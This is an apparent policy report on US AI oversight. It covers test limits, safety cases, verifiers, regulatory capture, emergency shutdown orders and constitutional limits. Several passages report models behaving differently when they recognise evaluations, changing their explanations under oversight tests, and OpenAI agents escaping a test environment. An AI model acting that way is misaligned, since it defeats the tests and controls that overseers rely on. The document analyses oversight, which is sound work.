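A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one internal test of computer use, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes went against what people intended, down from 18.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise that testers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI added that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. In its November system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

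A large number of such tests can miss a low rate of real misbehaviour. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but does something harmful in 1 of every 100 tasks that it takes to be real. Only 30 of 3,000 tests would then show how it ordinarily behaves, and it would have a 74% chance of passing all 30. If it did, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour at 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. Tests that look more like real work would help more, as would evidence from supervised use by the company's own staff.

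Testing some abilities requires studies with people, which are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written quiz, because someone can know the steps of an experiment without being able to carry them out. Its result is modestly reassuring about the models of mid-2025.

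However, a trial of that size can miss a large effect. Suppose the researchers split the novices evenly and a tenth of those without AI succeeded. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the success rate to about 27%, and it would probably miss a doubling. The models were also more than six months old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A regulator relying on such trials would have to delay each new model for months or judge it by results from an older one.

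Other risks have no agreed test. Khan names loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Both are among the main risks that OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate.

### Safety cases that do not rest on tests alone

The usual reply to these limits is that aviation engineers also combine testing with calculation to reach a failure rate of one in a billion. If an airliner has three separate hydraulic systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing can support the one-in-1,000 figure for each system.

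A company could build a safety case for a model in the same way. Suppose a person who wants help with a weapon has to get past the model's training to refuse, then a separate filter, and then staff who review suspicious accounts. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, 1 attempt in a million succeeds. About 300 trials without a failure would support the figure for each safeguard, or 900 in all. Testing the three together would take about 3 million trials to support the combined figure.

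The result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. A person might divide a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, which would tend to fool the filter as well as the model. If half of the requests that got past the first safeguard also got past the second, the combined rate would be 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Aircraft designers have also wrongly assumed that backup systems would fail independently. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, but in 1989 the tail engine of one burst in flight and its fragments disabled all three. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. Theft of a model's weights would similarly defeat all its safeguards at once, because the thief could run the model without the filter or the reviewers and train away its refusals. The security evidence therefore belongs in the application's main argument, not in a separate chapter.

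Some parts of a safety case need no probability. A company can argue that a model cannot attack an outside server, however it behaves, because it has no route to the internet. Inspectors can check the equipment, although OpenAI's models did get out of an isolated test environment in July. A company could also point to obstacles outside its control. AB 1864, one of the California bills that Lehane endorsed, would make suppliers of synthetic genes follow federal screening standards, so a person with a recipe for a pathogen might still be unable to buy the ingredients. A regulator should probably give some credit for such obstacles, but also consider that every company's safety case would cite the same ones, which might fail for all of them at once.

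The main objection to safety cases is that the company writes them and already believes its product is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A regulator that checked only whether each claim had a document attached would have approved this safety case.

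Reviewers therefore need the time and expertise to challenge the argument itself, especially its assumptions about which safeguards fail independently. Anthropic's proposal partly meets this need. The evaluator would have to publish any disagreement with the company's main claims, and the company generally could not restrict what else the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

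## Who would carry out the review

Under the main option in Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would examine the models, and the government could rarely overrule it. OpenAI would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine them instead. In aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the regulator's work.

| | Government agency | Licensed private verifier | Developer's own staff |
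| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | CAISI | The FRONTIER Act's verifiers; Europe's certifiers of medical devices | Boeing employees who act for the FAA |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who sees the model | Government testers, who may also have classified knowledge of weapons | The verifier's staff | Employees who already have access |
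| Who is liable | The developer, because the government is hard to sue | The developer, and perhaps the verifier | The developer |
| Where it fails | Political pressure, small budgets, slow hiring | The verifier needs the developer's business | Employees depend on the company they are checking |

### A government agency

The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its legal position is the same. It is a research unit under the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and companies work with it voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Congress has not written its duties into law, so an administration can change or drop them.

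By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, ExecutiveGov reported. Some covered unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Until publication resumes, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the later evaluations.

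CAISI's $10 million a year pays for about 22 people at rates estimated by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000, and adds roughly 30% for overheads, contracts and computing. The budget may cover somewhat more people, because IFP assumes that everyone earns the top ordinary civil-service salary. According to CAISI's website, none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff and, by Transformer's count, almost six times the money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the institute's funding at eight times CAISI's, apparently because it leaves out a temporary loan that raised CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

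IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its work under the White House's AI Action Plan, and $84 million to do all of it. Compulsory review of every frontier model is not in that plan and could cost more. The president requested $27 million in his 2027 budget. Representative Obernolte proposed $100 million during a committee session, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop.

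Money would not solve the problem of political control. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics told AP that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. Both could happen, because a reviewer in the White House would have more say over decisions and a company with friends there would have less to fear from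 a bad result.

Legislators have suggested several new homes for the work:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law, authorise $20 million and order a study of moving it out of the standards institute.
- Some members of the House have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also put testing in the Energy Department.
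- The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers.
- Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet department with power to authorise development and release.

The Energy Department is best suited to do the testing because it already employs nuclear weapons scientists and runs supercomputers. Private examiners often cannot lawfully hold the classified information needed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work. Creating the review office by statute would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its head.

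If a government agency approved a dangerous model, the victims probably could not collect damages from the agency. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the United States over how thoroughly the FAA had chosen to check an aircraft design. The agency would face embarrassment and perhaps a congressional inquiry, which may matter more to its staff than damages paid by the Treasury would.

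### Private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private companies or nonprofits, which it calls independent verification organizations. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office describes the system:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the new Under Secretary writes the rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier. The verifier may subcontract specialised work but stays responsible for all of it.
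3. The verifier assesses, on a continuing basis, whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are good enough. It can see unredacted records and assessments at any time.
4. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers an emergency order.
5. Every year the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's own audit office, reports to two committees on the state of the verification market, the verifiers' independence from the AI industry, and how to preserve it.

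A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also forbids serious misstatements in a verifier's reports.

Continuing access is the strongest part of the design, because a company can prepare for an annual inspection but cannot easily keep a false set of records all year. The referral rule is weaker, because a verifier would have to tell the government that its own client was about to cause a catastrophe, and the client would probably then hire another verifier. The top tier would contain perhaps five companies, so a verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left. The Comptroller General could report that verifiers had become too friendly with their clients, but only Congress or the Under Secretary could do anything about it.

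The 72 hours also start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a nervous verifier could keep asking for more information for weeks without breaking the rule. One improvement would be to require the verifier to report any serious unresolved disagreement with the developer, which would take less courage than declaring an imminent catastrophe.

### California and Illinois

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

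SB 813 creates a voluntary official designation for verifiers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough expertise, and manages conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the company it examines a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misleading reports, poor security, or a lack of independence.

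The ban on payment by results addresses only the most obvious conflict of interest. A verifier that gets the same fee whatever it finds still has a reason to report favorably, because a favorable report is more likely to win it next year's contract.

SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or releasing a model, but it gives companies an incentive to get one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An audit could also count against a company that ignored its warnings, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to ask for one.

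AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must first register. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that they may not seek a job with the client during the audit or punish employees who report wrongdoing, and that the state can remove offenders from the register. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

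The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, shortened the time that both laws had given the agency to prepare. It requires the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and work on the register by 1 December 2027. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing and California's might conflict with them. OpenAI supported both laws.

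Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. Under this kind of law, the developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor who only checks whether the company follows it can find violations but not inadequate precautions. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to assess whether the precautions are good enough, but it would also stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers. Its sponsors name SB 315 as one of the laws they want to override. California's two laws might survive because they mostly regulate auditors rather than developers.

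California may also go further. In November, four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state set safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also proposed giving verifiers licences that the state could revoke. One stated concern of their report is to prevent audits from becoming "regulatory theater", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). None of this is law, and legislators could introduce bills no earlier than 7 December.

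### The breast implants that nobody tested

Europe's experience with medical devices shows how an audit can become an empty formality. A company that makes a risky device chooses and pays a private certifier, known as a notified body, whose approval lets it sell the device throughout the European Union. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's design documents and quality control system. The documents described a medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for use in the body.

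TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It never tested an implant or examined the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved silicone. PIP knew about the visits in advance, and its staff hid the evidence. French government inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 after receiving reports of implants bursting, and found the unapproved material. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A British review later found that the implants ruptured at about twice the usual rate.

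A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud, but the company had gone bankrupt, so patients sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. It left compensation to national law. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, 11 years after the fraud was discovered.

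European legislators changed the rules while the court cases were still under way. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. A lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Certifiers also had to reapply for their own approval under tougher standards. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers could not get appointments, and in 2023 the EU gave them several more years to comply.

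An AI verifier that reads only a developer's safety framework and the developer's own test results is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. It needs to examine the product that customers get. The verifier could open ordinary accounts under names the developer does not know, ask the public service a set of test questions, and compare the answers with those of the version it reviewed. This would cost very little, and since copies of a model are identical, a mismatch would be good evidence that the developer had substituted a different version. The verifier should also compare the developer's computing records with its list of declared models. The FRONTIER Act's right to see records at any time would allow this. SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access, so what they can see depends on their contract with the developer. AP notes that the leading AI companies can already limit outside evaluators'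 access and do without their evaluations.

### The developer's own staff

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer approve some of the work on its behalf. When the agency was certifying the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, and about 45 FAA employees oversaw them. Boeing drew up 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the requirements, and the FAA at first delegated 28 of them. By late 2016 there were 91 plans, and the FAA had delegated 79.

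The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The original version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it could act at low speed and move the tail about four times as far, using only a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

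In October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until it crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more such crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

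A House committee investigated why the FAA had known so little. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Boeing decided the pay and promotion of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

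Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and it cannot delegate review of a critical new feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS and can be fined for pressuring the employees who act for the FAA. The FAA also took back issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and let Boeing resume part of that work only in September 2025. Airlines could not fly the MAX in the United States for 20 months. Its software now compares two sensors.

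American airlines built up an excellent safety record while the FAA was delegating a great deal, so the crashes do not show that all delegation is dangerous. Delegation failed here on a new feature that changed after the regulator had formed its view of it. That makes delegation risky for AI, where nearly every important feature is new and changes often. Salvador's scheme, in which the company runs the tests and the regulator repeats a sample, would work for familiar tests, such as checking whether known tricks still get past the safeguards. Tests for new abilities should stay with the regulator or an outside verifier.

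Salvador's requirement that companies notify the regulator of later changes would help too. The FAA officials should have heard about the change to MCAS before they agreed to leave the system out of the manual.

### Capture and the shortage of experts

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Even without bribery, a regulator that gets its information from the companies, hires from them and has staff who hope to work for them later will tend to adopt their views.

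AI is especially exposed to this because few people understand frontier models, and most of those who do have worked for a developer or might do so. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Burns came from Anthropic. Private verifiers have the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

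A strict ban on hiring from the industry would exclude many of the best examiners. A better compromise is a waiting period before examiners can join a company they have reviewed. Since 2002 an American company has had to change its auditor if it hires a member of the audit team into a top financial job within a year. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking work with a client during the audit, but an auditor who first raises the subject the day after it ends may be free to take the job. A one-year wait for the lead examiners would close that gap with few drawbacks, provided the verifier paid them enough to make the wait tolerable.

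The government has a harder time competing on pay. The top ordinary civil-service salary in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, and a leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. IFP suggests using special pay scales that federal law already allows for senior scientists. CAISI also requires its employees to be American citizens. This is understandable for secret work, but it rules out a large share of AI researchers.

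Fees could pay for better salaries. If five companies split the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs, each would pay about $17 million a year. For the hypothetical laboratory that earned $8 billion last year, this is 0.2% of revenue. Companies' fees already pay for well over half of the FDA's work on drugs. Critics worry that an agency funded by an industry will want to please it, so Congress should set the fee by law and give companies no say in how the agency spends the money.

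Changing examiners regularly helps prevent friendships from affecting the results. American accounting rules require the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years. But a new AI examiner would need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and with few qualified verifiers, the old one would soon return. Rotating staff within a verification firm, as Europe now requires for medical devices, would lose less knowledge than changing the whole firm.

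Liability would make verifiers more careful, but a small nonprofit, like a small developer, could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Legislators could require insurance, though insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened. Unlimited liability might leave nobody willing to do the work. Losing a licence is a more credible threat to a small verifier, but it would be less credible if there were only two or three verifiers, since the regulator would need all of them.

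The best-supported reply is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figure was well above it. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

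The experts who advised Newsom recommended that California consider assigning auditors, and Anthropic has suggested assigning them at random. The Gujarat result may not carry over fully, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The researchers also changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. A regulator copying the scheme should therefore do both. CAISI could rerun a sample of each verifier's tests with far fewer people than it would need to examine every model itself.

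## Powers to stop a model, and the legal limits on them

Some dangerous models will pass review, and others will become dangerous later, so a regulator also needs a way to stop a model that people are already using. Congress has never enacted such a power for AI. Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would create one, and so would a draft that senators were negotiating in September.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would often first learn of trouble from the incident report that a developer must file within 72 hours. The department would also take reports from the public, and large developers would normally send it a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Congress would get only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting by January 2028. Confidentiality should make developers more candid, but their customers might never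 learn which model had caused an incident.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that cuts off one group of users or forbids web access until the company restores a safeguard.

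The process has four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
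3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to 90 more, needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise.

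If the hypothetical laboratory requested a hearing on day 1 of a provisional order, the decision would be due by day 31 and the order would lapse on day 38. If it waited until day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, and the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order issued on day 45 could run to day 135. The laboratory had $8 billion in revenue last year, or about $22 million a day, so suspending all its sales until day 135 would cost it about $3 billion. An order against one model would cost less if customers could switch to an older one.

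Anyone who violates an order could pay up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That is less than half of the laboratory's daily revenue, but the Attorney General could also get a court injunction, and people who wilfully violate an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Developers would have some protection, because the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts and so could not keep renewing a temporary ban. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would decide the hearing, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though congressional committees would get a copy of each provisional order within three days.

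This procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use other powers for that purpose, such as the export controls they placed on Anthropic's models in 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by the Democratic representative Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, as well as to obey orders to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that a company would need to be able to block accounts, cut a model's computing power, disable single abilities, and move customers to a backup or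 an earlier version. The requirement to keep these abilities is the most useful part of the bill, because a company that has never prepared for a shutdown may be slow to carry one out. The FRONTIER Act has no explicit equivalent.

The Senate draft would let the government act earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

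| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Not reported |
| What it covers | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Hosted models that cost over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| What triggers it | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or signs of lost control, such as sabotaging a shutdown | A judgment that the model is unsafe to release |
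| How to challenge it | Hearing, then district court | Request to reconsider within 48 hours, then the federal appeals court in Washington | Federal court |
| Highest fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | Not reported |

The Kill Switch Act's triggers are mostly events that investigators can observe, which the government could prove more easily than an impending risk. But by the time one occurs, some of the harm may already have happened. The bill also generally excludes behaviour during controlled testing, so it might not have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, although its sponsors introduced it days after that incident became public.

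In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about fast attacks, since OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' escape. An order would be more useful against a slower problem, such as a company refusing to fix a newly discovered trick for getting weapons advice from its model. Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the minimum. That can happen under any safety standard, though carmakers still compete on crash-test ratings well above the legal minimum.

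### How regulators stop aircraft and drugs

The FAA can ground an aircraft type immediately. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and after many other countries had already done so. It also uses a more routine tool, the airworthiness directive, which forbids anyone to fly an aircraft of a given type until it has had a specified inspection or repair. To issue one, the agency only needs to find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. It issued one for the 737-9 MAX in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of an aircraft in flight.

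The FDA has limited power to stop sales of most drugs. It can order recalls of medical devices and some other products, but for an ordinary drug it has to ask the company or go to court to seize the stock. It can withdraw a drug's approval, but it must first offer the company a hearing, and the process is slow. In 2019, a large trial found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing its approval in October 2020 and withdrew it in April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an "imminent hazard", but this has happened only once, to the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

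The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to the imminent-hazard power than to airworthiness directives. If experience with that power is a guide, Commerce Secretaries would hardly ever issue them. A regulator would get more use from a power to order a specific repair to a model with a known fault, without having to show that a catastrophe was close. The bill leaves most such repairs to the private verifiers, who examine only the very large developers.

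### Whether an agency could act without a new statute

Without a new law from Congress, an administration could require approval only if an existing law gave it the authority. Mark and Scher, whose 2025 study argues that approval regulation can be constitutional, think no existing law does.

The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco, although nicotine arguably fitted the legal definition of a drug. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an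 ambiguous statute. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly treat approval of AI models as a major question.

The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. Nobody had challenged the order in court when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher think the law might let the government require reports about large training runs, but not stop a company from releasing a model. This is their firmest conclusion. But such a limit protects a company only if the company sues, and one that wants federal contracts may prefer to comply.

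A new statute would not solve the problem of speed. The White House can take 90 days to review an important proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting or answering comments, but the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules. A new compulsory form needs separate clearance, and the steps Mark and Scher list for it add up to 268 days, though they give the total as 208.

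One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI regulators from the usual rulemaking procedures. This would weaken useful checks, because outsiders' comments catch mistakes and courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not properly justified. A more cautious approach would be to keep the duties in formal rules and put the detailed tests in guidance, which agencies can revise faster. The FAA does this with its advisory circulars, which describe acceptable ways to show compliance.

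### Whether approval would be censorship

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are most hostile to a "prior restraint", which blocks speech before anyone can hear it. If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring approval before release looks like a prior restraint.

In the best-known software case, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed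 that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that Congress had targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that only a machine reads. They think the amendment probably protects a model's answers as the user's speech. The Supreme Court has not settled any of this. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

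Mark and Scher argue that a requirement for government approval could survive even if models are protected as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system, but accepted that such a system could be valid if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove its case. A rule that ignores the content of speech need only be substantially related to an important government interest, while a rule about content, such as one against explaining how to make a pathogen, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to listed terrorist groups, and did not require proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help defend rules aimed at biological weapons, though some judges might find the risk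 of losing control of AI too abstract. Mark and Scher could also have cited *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld, on national security grounds, a law that threatened to close an app with 170 million American users.

The strongest opposing argument is based on a model's answers rather than its weights. Nobody reads a video game's machine code either, yet the Court protected games as speech in 2011. The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because people have a right to receive it. A developer also chooses in training what its model will say, much as an editor does, and the Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies' choices about what to show can be expression. On this view, a regulator who holds back a model until its answers change is censoring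 millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. Mark and Scher acknowledge part of this objection, since safety training can also change a model's political slant, but they think better methods could reduce such side effects.

The opposing argument is strongest on the burden of proof. A drug company must prove that its drug is safe, but under *Freedman* the government must justify a refusal, and Mark and Scher recommend the same for AI. Their constitutionally safe version of approval is therefore weaker than the FDA's, because a model would be released if its tests were inconclusive. In *Freedman*, the Court also offered as a model a procedure that required a hearing within a day and a decision within two days of the hearing's end, much faster than a three-month technical review. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but its bar on court review of provisional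 orders could be vulnerable if judges decided that a model was speech.

Courts might well avoid these problems by treating hacking and escape from control as conduct rather than speech. Rules on security and containment would probably survive, as would tests for a few weapons-related abilities. Blocking the release of an open-weight model carries the greatest legal risk, because such a release looks most like publication.

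### What a refused developer is owed

The government may not take away property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. This protects a company only if it has a property interest to lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer had no right to a hearing when his one-year contract ran out, because he had no legitimate claim to another year. A developer seeking its first approval is in a similar position, though Mark and Scher warn that a court might decide otherwise because of the money the developer has already spent. They suggest licences that lapse unless renewed on time, so that no company acquires a permanent claim.

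Withdrawing an existing approval requires more process. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. The Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry this way in 1908, and in 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act's process would probably meet these requirements, since the developer sees the evidence and gets a decision within about 40 days.

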